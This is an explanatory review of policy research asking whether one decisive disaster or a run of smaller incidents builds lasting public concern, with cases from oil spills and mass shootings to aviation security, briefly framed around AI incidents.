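# Single Catastrophes and Accumulating Incidents: Which Builds Lasting Public Concern?

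## What counts as a disaster, a cluster and lasting concern

Public concern about a danger can follow a single disaster, or it can grow out of many smaller harms, none of them a disaster on its own. Researchers disagree about which pattern produces more lasting concern. Some think a society needs one decisive event before it acts, while others think harms add up until people can no longer ignore them. Others expect repetition to dull people's feelings, and still others think organisers and institutions matter most, whatever the pattern of events. The same disagreement now appears in debates about artificial intelligence, where it is unclear whether a steady stream of incidents could build lasting concern without a catastrophe.

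When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Americans soon saw oiled wildlife on the television news. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) credits the spill with breaking a long deadlock in Congress over oil spills and leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The opioid overdose problem, by contrast, had no clear starting day. Doctors began to report a rise in deaths in the early 2000s, according to a college textbook chapter, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, and official attention grew as the figures changed.

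An airliner crash kills more people at once than several car accidents scattered across towns and months, and it gets far more attention, although flying is safer than driving. A faulty car part, by contrast, may lead to years of complaints from separate drivers, and each complaint looks like one person's bad luck.

### How a condition becomes a recognised problem

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the most widely used account of how governments come to notice problems in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people working on health care and transportation policy. *Political analysis*, a training resource from the health research network Cochrane, summarises his idea that a bad condition becomes a public problem when people compare it with a better state of affairs, compare their country's record with another's, or move the condition from one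 category to another. An overdose, for example, can be treated as a crime or as a medical failure, and the choice affects who has to answer for it.

Kingdon described three ways that conditions come to officials' attention. One is the problem indicator, a routinely collected measure, such as a death rate or the unemployment rate, whose change can show that a problem exists or is getting worse. Changes in indicators seldom draw officials' attention on their own, and many get no response. Advocates also choose the numbers that suit their case. *Defining a policy 'problem'*, a teaching page from Queensland University of Technology, gives the example of lengthening waits for elective surgery, which tend to prompt news stories about underfunded hospitals.

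Another route is feedback from existing programmes. This includes formal evaluations and inquiries, as well as casework, letters and routine contact between an agency and the people it deals with. Drivers' complaints to a safety regulator are one example. If someone counts the complaints and publishes the total, they also become an indicator, so the boundary between the two routes depends partly on how an agency uses the feedback it receives.

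The remaining route is the focusing event, Kingdon's term for what supplies the push he thought indicators often need. It can be a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. QUT cites Marshall Perron as an example of personal experience. Perron, chief minister of Australia's Northern Territory, pursued voluntary euthanasia legislation there after his mother and a friend died painful deaths.

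Reform takes more than recognition of a problem. Kingdon described problems, proposed solutions and politics as three streams that run more or less independently. When they meet, they open a policy window, a limited period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. Policy entrepreneurs, people who already favour a solution and have been looking for a problem to attach it to, try to use the window before it closes.

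### What makes an event a focusing event

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, found Kingdon's use of "focusing event" too broad. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) argues that symbols and personal experiences have no clear time and place, so researchers cannot compare the agenda before and after them as they can with a dated event. His book *After Disaster* (1997) had already narrowed the definition to five conditions.

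The event must be sudden, which excludes a trend that has been worsening for years. Suddenness also has political consequences, because interested parties cannot prepare for the event and officials can claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

A focusing event must also be relatively rare. Birkland did not specify how rare, and some cases fit the condition awkwardly. He treats American school shootings as focusing events, although they have recurred since the mid-1990s. Each shooting is sudden, but how long they can keep recurring and still count as "relatively rare" is a matter of judgment.

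The event must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania qualifies under the second criterion. Some of the fuel melted, but there was no visible damage and, by all accounts, nobody died.

The actual or possible harm must fall mainly on a definable place or a "community of interest", meaning a group, such as airline passengers, whose members share a stake but need not live near one another.

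Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time. A hazard that specialists have tracked for a decade does not qualify, even if it shocks the public, because those specialists have had years to decide what it means and who should deal with it.

Birkland called anything that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, because how much attention an event will draw becomes clear only afterwards. In his own work, he looked for effects over the following two years. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that the effects vary with the kind of event and with how the groups in that policy area are organised. The word "potential" also avoids a circular argument. If researchers used "focusing event" only for disasters that had changed policy, then "focusing events change policy" would be true by definition, and the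 evidence would exclude disasters that changed nothing.

The definition leaves out even the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the national press. Commentators quickly called it a focusing event, but DeLeo and colleagues found that it failed several of Birkland's conditions because experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded over months, and it struck everywhere. They also concede that no clear line separates events from indicators. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, case counts rose so fast that they had much the same effect as a sudden shock. It seems best to treat sudden and gradual as the two ends of a scale.

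### Clusters, slow harms and triggers

Birkland's conditions describe one event at a time. Kingdon had noticed that events can also reinforce each other. People may dismiss a single crash as a fluke but see a trend when another soon follows. The transportation specialists Kingdon interviewed mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after a midair collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the following year.

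A cluster is a set of separate incidents that share a product, a cause or a type of harm. Sometimes the link is obvious, as when one mass shooting resembles the last. Often somebody has to find it, as when an engineer or a lawyer traces ten crashes in ten states to the same part.

A slow harm is damage that builds gradually across many people, with no single moment at which it becomes a disaster. The same case can involve both a cluster and a slow harm. For example, fatal overdoses from one class of drug form a cluster of incidents, each with a date and a victim. If the overdoses continue in a town for fifteen years, the damage to the town is a slow harm.

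A trigger is an incident in a cluster after which the whole cluster gets attention. It may be no worse than the incidents before it. A focusing event can reveal a danger for the first time, whereas a trigger makes people look again at earlier harms, which someone had often already reported. Observers identify both triggers and focusing events in hindsight, so they may credit an incident with attention that a reporter's investigation or a lawsuit drew.

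### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay published during the surge of American interest in pollution, the economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of what happens after people notice a problem. He thought that attention to most domestic problems passes through five stages, nearly always in the same order.

In the pre-problem stage, the bad condition exists and may alarm a few experts, but the public pays little attention. Downs claimed that conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be once the public takes an interest, citing racism, poverty and malnutrition. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, a dramatic series of events or something else makes people suddenly aware of the problem, and they are both alarmed and euphoric about how quickly society can solve it. In the third stage, people realise that a solution would take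 money and that millions of people may benefit from the arrangement that does the damage, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Interest then declines gradually because some people grow discouraged, others find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By this time, another problem is usually entering the stage of alarmed discovery.

In the fifth, post-problem stage, interest returns only in brief bursts, but the agencies and programmes founded during the excitement mostly survive. Problems that have been through the cycle therefore almost always get more attention and effort, on average, than problems still in the first stage, before anyone has discovered them. People who cite Downs for the idea that the public forgets tend to leave out this point. The point brings him closer to Birkland, who stressed that events can produce lasting institutional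 change.

Downs thought that only some problems follow this course. These tend to harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Television showed the urban riots of the 1960s night after night, and interest in their causes fell sharply once the riots, or the coverage, stopped.

His evidence was his own observation. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using 2,071 cases in which the US federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, which came during the peak of public concern or just after it. In five areas that they compared before and after the peak, activity averaged 66 percent higher afterwards.

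That figure deserves some caution because Peters and Hogwood's "1930s" cover less than seven years, while their "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, which makes the later period look more active. When their counts are converted to yearly rates, welfare still shows about twice as much activity after its peak decade as before, but transportation falls from roughly 2.2 changes a year to 1.8. They also acknowledge that new organisations are an imperfect sign of new policy, since governments sometimes reorganise without changing policy. The broad finding that activity usually stays above its starting level after a peak looks sound for some areas and unproven for others.

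### Four measures of lasting concern

Concern is lasting if it stays above its earlier level after news coverage of any one incident has faded. Concern can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

Attention is how much people notice a problem, and researchers estimate it from news stories or internet searches. Opinion is what people favour, such as stricter rules or more spending. Priority is how much the problem matters to them compared with other issues; the polling firm Gallup has long asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Institutions are the laws, budgets, agencies and court rulings that remain.

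Downs's own example shows how much these can diverge. In 1965 Gallup gave Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should attend to most. Pollution was chosen by 17 percent, and by 53 percent in 1970, just after the first Earth Day. *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of polls up to 1977 by the American research institute Resources for the Future, reports that environmental stories lost their prominence in the news after 1972. Pollution also largely disappeared from the answers when pollsters asked people to name the biggest problems without giving them a list. The cycle was therefore complete for attention and priority. Yet the share of Americans who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34 percent in 1973 to 66 percent in 1976, and Congress had meanwhile passed strong environmental laws.

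The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. People answering an open question tend to name whatever has been on television, while a direct question reminds them of the subject and lets them call it serious without giving anything up. When a 1977 survey set pollution against jobs, 42 percent put production and jobs first, 29 percent chose cleaner air or water, and 18 percent called both important. That is weaker support than the 66 percent, but it hardly suggests that the public had lost interest.

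Institutions can change more or less than the other three measures would suggest. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings draw intense attention but do not often lead to policy change, partly because rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) stresses that getting onto the agenda and getting a law passed are separate hurdles, since a proposal with public support can still fail if an opponent holds a veto. A lack of reform therefore does not prove that the public is unconcerned, and a new law does not prove that the public asked for it. Politicians on the right had wanted many provisions of the USA Patriot Act for years before Congress passed it, weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

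### Where the cases fall

The table sorts the main cases by the pattern of harm alone. Some placements are rough. A crash caused by a defective part is sudden, but evidence of the defect builds slowly. Researchers still dispute how much social media contributes to teenagers' mental health problems, and there are few separate incidents to count. The oil spill and the pandemic are included for comparison.

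| Case | Sudden or gradual | Single or repeated |
|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | Sudden | Single |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Gradual | Single |
| Mass shootings in the United States | Sudden | Repeated |
| Opioid epidemic | Gradual | Repeated |
| Vehicle defects | Sudden crashes, gradual evidence | Repeated |
| Social media and teenagers' mental health | Gradual | Repeated, with few distinct incidents |
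| AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 | Mixed | Repeated |

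## The case that a single decisive event is needed

People who think lasting public concern requires a disaster start from the scarcity of attention. Problems such as tanker safety or aircraft maintenance are handled by what political scientists call policy subsystems, each usually made up of the regulators, companies, legislators and experts who deal with the problem for a living. Hundreds of subsystems can work at once, but a president or a whole legislature can take up only a few matters at a time, so most problems stay with their specialists for years. In Birkland's account, a focusing event can bring a problem out of its subsystem and to the attention of national leaders. Some people who worry about AI look to a "warning shot", an alarming event short of catastrophe, for much the same reason.

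### From shock to law

When an event is sudden, specialists lose their head start because they learn of it when everyone else does. They also lose some of their control over who takes part. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, on whom Birkland draws, argue that extra attention to a policy is usually unfavourable and weakens the small group that had been running the policy undisturbed. Outsiders who want change can then say that the government could have prevented the disaster, or made it milder, by adopting the remedy they were already recommending.

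Reformers are in a hurry while a policy window is open. Opponents benefit from delay because a slower debate gives people time to notice what the remedy would cost, and Downs expected public interest to start fading at that stage. If the reformers win, they get a law or an agency that can outlast the public's interest.

This argument explains how people can neglect well-documented harms for decades. But it depends on a series of steps, any of which can fail. People may blame the disaster on bad luck, or the outsiders may have no remedy ready.

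### What an event seems to reveal

The death toll is a poor guide to how alarmed people become. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, offers an explanation. It summarises studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how controllable, familiar or deadly they seemed. Two dimensions explained most of the variation in the ratings. One was dread, which was high for hazards seen as uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. The other was how unknown a hazard seemed, which was higher if it was new, invisible or slow to show its effects.

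Slovic argued that these dimensions determine much of an accident's signal value, meaning what it seems to reveal about future danger. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic's main example was Three Mile Island, an accident that killed nobody but that he blamed for stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors around the world and greater public opposition to nuclear power.

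*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Slovic and others, describes how such a signal travels. Most people hear about a hazard from scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners or friends. The paper calls these intermediaries "amplification stations" because each can strengthen or weaken the signal by choosing what to pass on and how to describe it. People then respond, perhaps by refusing to buy a product or demanding regulation, and the cost of these responses can spread from one company to its whole industry and even to unrelated technologies.

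A framework that allows signals to grow or shrink can fit almost any outcome after the fact, so it predicts little on its own. It does correct one omission in the simple version of the argument. Everyone may hear about a disaster on the same evening, but they hear about it from people who have already begun to decide how alarming it is.

### Four kinds of disaster compared

In *After Disaster*, Birkland examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded the deaths and property damage from each event and estimated how many people it might affect, then measured how much the agenda grew around it. His model also included news coverage, the number of groups that spoke up and their attitude to existing policy (Birkland, 2005, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, lecture slides). To see what the attention was about, he looked at what witnesses discussed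 at congressional hearings.

Earthquakes and hurricanes both wreck buildings and kill people, but their political effects differed. Witnesses at hurricane hearings mostly talked about disaster relief. Witnesses at earthquake hearings also talked about relief when discussing a particular earthquake, but otherwise they mainly talked about a federal programme for reducing damage in advance. California passed a law on school buildings after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, and laws on hospitals and on building near faults after the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. The only hurricane Birkland found with comparable influence on state policy was Andrew, which exposed shoddy construction and weak enforcement of building codes in Florida in 1992.

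His explanation had little to do with the size of the disasters. Engineers and earthquake scientists had formed a large professional community that kept pressing for safer buildings, while hurricanes had only a small one. Several big earthquakes struck the same state, which had the capacity to apply what it learned. Nobody can forecast an earthquake, which adds to the dread, whereas hurricane warnings give people time to evacuate. Earthquake protection relies on engineering, but hurricane protection often means limits on land use, which are generally unpopular. All these factors favor action on earthquakes over action on hurricanes, so comparing the two hazards cannot show which factor mattered most.

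Birkland called both areas "policy without publics" because most of the pressure for new policy came from experts. A run of new earthquake laws is therefore weak evidence that ordinary Californians stayed worried about earthquakes.

Oil spills and nuclear accidents involved more open conflict. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often than before and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil companies appeared less often and discussed spills in general. The nuclear industry, by contrast, was much more willing to testify after Three Mile Island. The accident had left no visible damage, so the industry could present it as proof that its backup safety systems worked. The two sides had also been fighting over nuclear power for years and had settled positions before the accident.

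The history of nuclear power casts doubt on Slovic's main example, the accident at Three Mile Island. Birkland cites Baumgartner and Jones's finding that the closed circle of officials and legislators who promoted nuclear power had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident, and that by then civilian nuclear power was practically dead as an option in the United States. The accident may well have frightened people and hardened opposition, but the industry's decline had already begun, so it is poor evidence of how much the accident did.

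### The *Exxon Valdez* and the Oil Pollution Act

The *Exxon Valdez* spill is a better example for the decisive-event view. In March 1989 the tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Congress had by then argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws.

Birkland attributes much of what followed to the setting. He suggests that the spill would have looked like one more insult to the environment in an industrial area, but Alaska stood for untouched wilderness. He also thinks that satellite-age television helped, and wonders whether the same spill would have had as much influence twenty years earlier. The second point is open to question, because pictures of oiled beaches and birds after a 1969 well blowout off Santa Barbara, California, helped to build the environmental movement.

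The dispute over blame began at once. Exxon blamed an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference, according to Birkland's slides. The Oil Pollution Act still became law in August 1990. It raised the liability of companies that spill oil, funded cleanup and required tankers to switch to double hulls over the following years.

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and other tankers spilled oil in between. In February 1990, for example, the *American Trader* fouled beaches in southern California. Kingdon had observed that a second accident can make an apparent fluke look like a trend, so later spills may have contributed to the law, even though the *Exxon Valdez* is the standard American example of a single decisive event.

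### Port Arthur

On 28 April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's police ministers agreed on a national scheme that included registration of all firearms and a ban, with limited exceptions, on semi-automatic rifles.

Campaigners had wanted these measures for years. Simon Chapman, a public health researcher who took part in the campaign, describes the stalemate in *The campaign for gun control*, a chapter of his book *Over Our Dead Bodies*. Police ministers had discussed gun control at 20 of their 29 meetings. In December 1987, after a mass shooting in Queen Street, Melbourne, a national summit ended without agreement, and the premier of New South Wales walked out saying that reform would require a massacre in Tasmania. In 1991 another gunman killed eight people in a Sydney shopping centre, and the Tasmanian parliament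 gave its police minister the power to ban certain rapid-fire weapons, but he did not use it until a week after Port Arthur.

The polls that Chapman collected suggest that the massacre did not change the public's mind, because support for gun control was already high. In August 1991, 90 percent of respondents in Sydney and 89 percent in Melbourne wanted a ban on semi-automatic weapons. In May 1996, days after the massacre, a national poll found 90 percent support for a ban on automatic and semi-automatic guns. The questions and areas differ, but support had little room to rise. In New South Wales, a health survey published a month before the massacre found that 90 percent favoured gun registration. The state's health minister dismissed the survey as no better than an opinion poll.

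Port Arthur changed what politicians were willing to do. Labor leaders in New South Wales believed tougher gun laws had cost them the 1988 election and avoided the subject afterwards. Chapman, who is not neutral on this issue, thinks the gun lobby's strength came from playing one party off against the other. That tactic no longer worked when John Howard, a conservative prime minister whose coalition relied on rural voters, backed the reforms. Premiers who had opposed registration announced that they supported it.

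Port Arthur supports the decisive-event view, because years of shootings, campaigning and near-unanimous polls had produced only a patchwork of state laws, and it took a catastrophe to produce a national one. But those years had also supplied the plan for that law and the people to argue for it. *Australia's 'Perfect Storm' of Gun Control* (2019) calls the massacre "the last straw", and notes that earlier shootings had already made guns a prominent issue. Because Port Arthur came at the end of a series of mass shootings, nobody can say how Australia would have reacted if it had come first.

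### Bondi Beach

Australia tightened its gun laws after another mass shooting three decades later. On 14 December 2025, a father and son shot dead 15 people at a Hanukkah festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Within days, New South Wales limited how many guns a person could own, reclassified some weapons and cut licence terms from five years to two. On 20 January 2026, the federal parliament passed a law setting up a national gun buyback and tightening background checks, as Arab News reported in *Australia passes tougher laws on guns, hate crimes after Bondi shooting* (2026). In the Prime Minister's announcement, *National Gun Buyback Scheme*, the government said it was finishing the job Howard had begun.

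This time, the conservative coalition voted against the gun bill, and the government needed the Greens to pass it. The buyback also depended on the states. By early October 2026, only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined, according to Orange City Life's *Buyback bookings*. Queensland's premier said he would "absolutely not" take part. In September, the New South Wales opposition, which had supported stronger laws after the attack, promised to freeze the buyback until an inquiry had reported, according to The Queenslander's *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback* (2026). The first police stations are due to accept guns on 2 November.

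Polls show little sign that the public had turned against reform. YouGov's *Australians overwhelmingly support stronger gun laws following Bondi attack* put support for stronger laws at 92 percent in the week after the shooting. A January poll by another firm, Essential, found 63 percent in favour and 18 percent against, according to Predavec's *Results of polling on firearms ownership caps*. The two figures are hard to compare to track a change in support, because YouGov had offered two kinds of tightening and one option to leave the laws alone, but both show a large majority for tighter laws.

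The parties also disagreed about what problem Bondi exemplified. The government treated it as a failure of gun control as well as an antisemitic terrorist attack, while the opposition leader in New South Wales said she was more concerned about organised crime, terrorism and illegal trafficking. This disagreement fits Birkland's later view of focusing events. He originally expected them to reveal causes and narrow the debate, but by 2019 he thought that a large event often becomes a symbol that each side can interpret to suit its aims. He now says that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create new politics by themselves.

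### How long concern lasts after one disaster

Gallup has repeatedly asked Americans whether they worry that they or a family member will become a victim of terrorism. About a quarter were very or somewhat worried in the spring of 2000. The share rose to almost 60 percent in the weeks after the September 11 attacks, fell to about 35 percent by the end of November 2001, and mostly stayed between a third and a half over the next two decades.

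That looks like lasting concern, since the figure settled above its level in 2000. The rise is less clear when measured from April 1995, just after the Oklahoma City bombing, when about 42 percent were worried, as many as in many years after 2001. Later attacks also kept renewing the fear, and the polls don't show how much of it was due to September 11 alone. The priority Americans gave to terrorism faded much more clearly. In October 2001, 46 percent named it as the country's most important problem, but by the early 2010s only a few percent did, although the Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003, remained.

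The nuclear disaster at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011 had much weaker effects on opinion in some places than in others. Gallup found 57 percent of Americans in favour of nuclear power just before the accident and the same share a year later, but Germany decided within months to close all its reactors. Switzerland also decided to phase out nuclear power, and Italian voters rejected a return to it. Hurka therefore goes too far in *Rampage Shootings and Gun Control* (2017) when he contrasts Germany with other countries that he says showed no political reaction at all, though the differences between countries were large.

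Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023, when much of the public concern that had led to the policy had already faded. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices, and a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that about six in ten Germans thought the nuclear exit was wrong.

Approval of strict gun laws seems to have lasted in Australia, but politicians lost interest in the details. Governments did not agree to establish a National Firearms Register until 2023, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Port Arthur massacre*, 27 years after the massacre. By early 2026 Australians owned about 4.1 million guns, which the Minister for Home Affairs called a record in *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws*. A lasting law can even make it easier for people to stop thinking about a problem, because they assume somebody is dealing with it.

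### Disasters that change little

The main objection to the decisive-event view is that most disasters lead to little lasting change. The Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 killed 11 workers and released far more oil than the *Exxon Valdez*. The government broke up the agency that had overseen offshore drilling, but Congress passed no safety law comparable to the Oil Pollution Act.

Defenders of the view reply that only some disasters qualify. The event must be sudden, rare and visibly harmful, and using the policy window it opens also requires a proposal and a receptive government. This reply is reasonable as long as defenders don't judge which disasters qualify by their effects, a circular argument that Birkland's word "potential" was meant to prevent.

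Hurka avoids part of this problem by starting from the events. He examined 17 mass shootings in Western Europe, 12 of which set off a debate about gun policy. In his opening comparison, the deadlier attack had less direct effect on the law. In September 2001, a licensed gun owner killed 14 politicians in the regional parliament of Zug, Switzerland, with no direct effect on Swiss gun law. In May 2006, a man in Antwerp, Belgium, bought a rifle legally and killed a woman and a child, and Belgium soon overhauled its gun laws. Hurka argues that severity and press coverage can put gun control on the agenda, but so can an approaching election or a party that has made the issue its own.

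His results bear on whether a disaster is enough to bring about reform, but studies that begin with disasters cannot show whether one is *needed*. Hurka believes that gun laws rarely change without an outside push, often a mass shooting, but he also mentions countries that changed theirs to comply with European rules. A proper test would begin with reforms and look for the events that preceded them. Birkland's list of earthquake laws gives a small indication of what such a test might find. It pairs most of the state laws with a single earthquake, but the entry for the federal act of 1977, which set up the national programme, reads "various", including an earthquake in Alaska 13 years earlier and another in China.

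## The case that accumulated harms can build concern

If several earthquakes can contribute to one law, perhaps several smaller harms can contribute to lasting concern. People who say that harms "add up" may mean either of two things. The strong claim is that repeated small harms are enough to increase concern until the public or the government acts, even if no single incident stands out. The weak claim is that accumulation makes a later trigger more effective, because earlier incidents leave behind evidence, proposals and people who know the subject.

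Only the strong claim conflicts with the view that a society needs a decisive event. Someone who holds the weak claim can accept that Port Arthur was decisive and still credit the earlier shootings and campaigns with part of its effect. A reform that follows many small harms therefore supports the strong claim only if it had no trigger, or had one so ordinary that the next incident would have prompted it too.

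### Ignored signals and sudden jumps

*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) gives the most developed account of how pressure builds. It starts from the observation that governments have too much information, because agencies, lobby groups and think tanks compete to supply it. An ideal official would weigh all these signals, combine them into one index and change policy in proportion. Jones and Baumgartner argue that real officials focus on one or two indicators and neglect the rest, and they call this habit "indicator lock". The gap between the policy and what the full evidence would justify then widens until officials can no longer ignore it, and they often overcorrect. Jones and Baumgartner call this pattern disproportionate information processing, because most signals get too small a response and a few get too large a response.

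One example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant until the press published photographs. The photographs were a trigger, although they showed abuse that had already happened.

Institutions add delays of their own, which Jones and Baumgartner call friction. An American law needs the agreement of both houses of Congress and usually the president, so opponents have several chances to block it. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) compares the result to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates of the earth's crust together while pressure builds, until they slip all at once.

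One example is Social Security, the American public pension. Between 1939 and 1950, Congress made only minor changes to it, despite appeals from two presidents, reports from advisory commissions and dozens of bills. Then, in August 1950, President Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 percent and greatly widened coverage. Spending grew by 25 percent in the next fiscal year and 37 percent the year after. No disaster preceded the law, so it could support the claim that accumulated harms can build concern without one. But much of the recorded pressure came from presidents, commissions and legislators, and it is not clear that ordinary Americans were growing more worried.

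Jones and Baumgartner also worked with another political scientist, James Stimson, to build a computer simulation of friction. In each period, an institution with a threshold receives a random signal. A signal above the threshold gets a full response. A weaker one gets a partial response or none, and the unanswered part is added to the next signal. Suppose, for simplicity, that the threshold is 3, every signal has a strength of 1, and the institution ignores any total that does not exceed the threshold. The first three signals bring the total to 3 without a response, and the fourth brings it to 4, so the institution responds. This illustrates the strong claim, because the fourth signal is no stronger than the other three.

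The simulation also includes negative signals, which cancel some of the accumulated pressure, so a problem may "blow over" before it reaches the threshold. A steady supply of problems therefore does not guarantee a response, even in a model designed to let pressure accumulate.

### What budget changes can show

Nobody can observe this pressure directly, so Jones and Baumgartner look at its results. If officials combined many independent signals and responded in proportion, the central limit theorem implies that policy changes would roughly follow a bell curve, with plenty of moderate changes and hardly any enormous ones. If officials instead ignore most signals and overreact to a few, there should be more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones. Jones and Baumgartner measure the difference with a statistic called kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a distribution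 with a tall peak and long tails.

Jones and Baumgartner combined five randomly generated indicators, none of which followed a bell curve. The kurtosis of the total was 2.94 when they weighted the indicators equally and 5.65 when they gave one indicator 80 percent of the weight.

They then turned to the US federal budget for fiscal years 1947 to 2003. They calculated the annual percentage change in each spending category, adjusted for inflation, and plotted all the changes in one histogram. Most changes were small, few were moderate, and there were far more huge ones than in a bell curve. *Explaining Punctuations*, which extends the data to 2009, found the same shape.

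If friction is responsible, the pattern should be more extreme in institutions where action is harder. Jones and colleagues found average kurtosis of about 6 for news coverage, elections and the stock market, about 23 for hearings, laws and other parts of the policy process, and about 72 for budgets. The fit is rough. For example, laws scored lower than congressional hearings, although passing a law is much harder. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction also increased at later stages of policymaking in Belgium and Denmark.

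Researchers still disagree about the measure. Jones and colleagues acknowledged that a few extreme values can distort it, and left out changes of more than 1,000 percent. Later work has often used a variant called l-kurtosis, but Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a challenge from scholars who regard gradual change and sudden jumps as separate features. If they are separate, it would be hard to capture both with a single number.

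The budget evidence has a more serious weakness as support for accumulation, because long tails can appear even when ignored problems don't pile up. In another of Jones and Baumgartner's simulations, the institution carried nothing over from one period to the next. The program cubed each signal, so that a signal of 0.5 shrank to 0.125 and a signal of 2 grew to 8, and kurtosis still rose from about 3 to 36. A government that underreacted to small shocks and overreacted to large ones would leave a similar budget record, and that behavior is closer to the decisive-event view. To find out whether pressure built up before a jump, researchers have to look at individual cases.

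Budgets are also a poor measure of public concern. Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson, in a paper in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, expect public priorities to have less influence on decisions where friction is high. If they are right, people could worry about a problem for years before their concern affected the law.

Crime in the 1980s is a better case for the strong claim. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) describes a cycle in which rising crime brought more news coverage and public attention, which led to more policymaking, which brought still more coverage and attention. The cycle continued even after crime had stopped rising. The upward trend seems to have started it without any one outstanding crime. But if attention kept growing after the harm had levelled off, journalists and politicians must have contributed to that growth.

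### What one event leaves for the next

The weak claim needs evidence that people use what they learned from earlier incidents. Most research on focusing events has examined one event at a time, which makes such learning hard to see. *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement, 2015) proposes following a whole policy area for decades, because an idea that fails after one disaster may succeed after another. *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change* (O'Donovan, 2017) argues that an event's rarity matters less than how events accumulate over time, which directly challenges Birkland's condition that focusing events be relatively rare.

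Unresolved damage from past events may also build a public belief that existing policies are not working, as it does in a model by Deegan (2003) in *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making*. Repeated floods and storms can similarly persuade legislators to plan for the next disaster. The US Congress used to put together a separate relief package after each disaster, until the Disaster Relief Act of 1950 replaced this practice with a general law, as Birkland recounts in *Learning from Earthquakes and Hurricanes*.

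### Aviation security before and after 11 September

American aviation security is the clearest example of learning across events. In 1985, hijackers seized TWA Flight 847 after it left Athens. Jane Garvey, who headed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at the time of the 2001 attacks, later described the hijacking as one of the most important in a series of incidents that drew attention to threats against American airlines overseas. As part of its response, the government revived its programme of armed air marshals.

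In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. A presidential commission reported in 1990 that the American aviation security system was "seriously flawed" and needed major reform. Congress passed an aviation security law the same year, but concern seems to have faded in the early 1990s.

In July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, killing 230 people and helping to put terrorism back on the agenda. Cobb and Primo (2003) report in *The Plane Truth* that the crash was the year's top press story. President Clinton asked the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security to address security first and report within 45 days, with a plan for machines that could detect sophisticated explosives. The commission delivered its initial report, containing twenty recommendations, on 9 September. Investigators later concluded that the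 crash was an accident, caused by vapour exploding in a fuel tank.

All this activity led to fewer changes than the reports had urged. In October 1996, Congress ordered the FAA to study how to pay for airport security and to propose legislation. The FAA found no consensus on funding, recommended no change to the division of responsibilities and proposed no law. According to *Air Security and Terrorist Threats*, airlines had long resisted some measures, such as matching every bag to a passenger on board, because of the cost and inconvenience. The group Victims of Pan Am Flight 103, which is not a neutral source, blames the airlines and the FAA for measures still missing in 2001.

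After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government took over most of the responsibility for airport security within about two months. Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, concludes that the attacks opened a policy window for ideas that, in large part, already existed. Warnement reports Birkland's finding that Pan Am 103 and TWA 800 had prompted a thorough debate about these ideas, which made them easier to adopt quickly. Cobb and Primo likewise describe the changes as unprecedented in scope and speed, but say that none of the issues was new.

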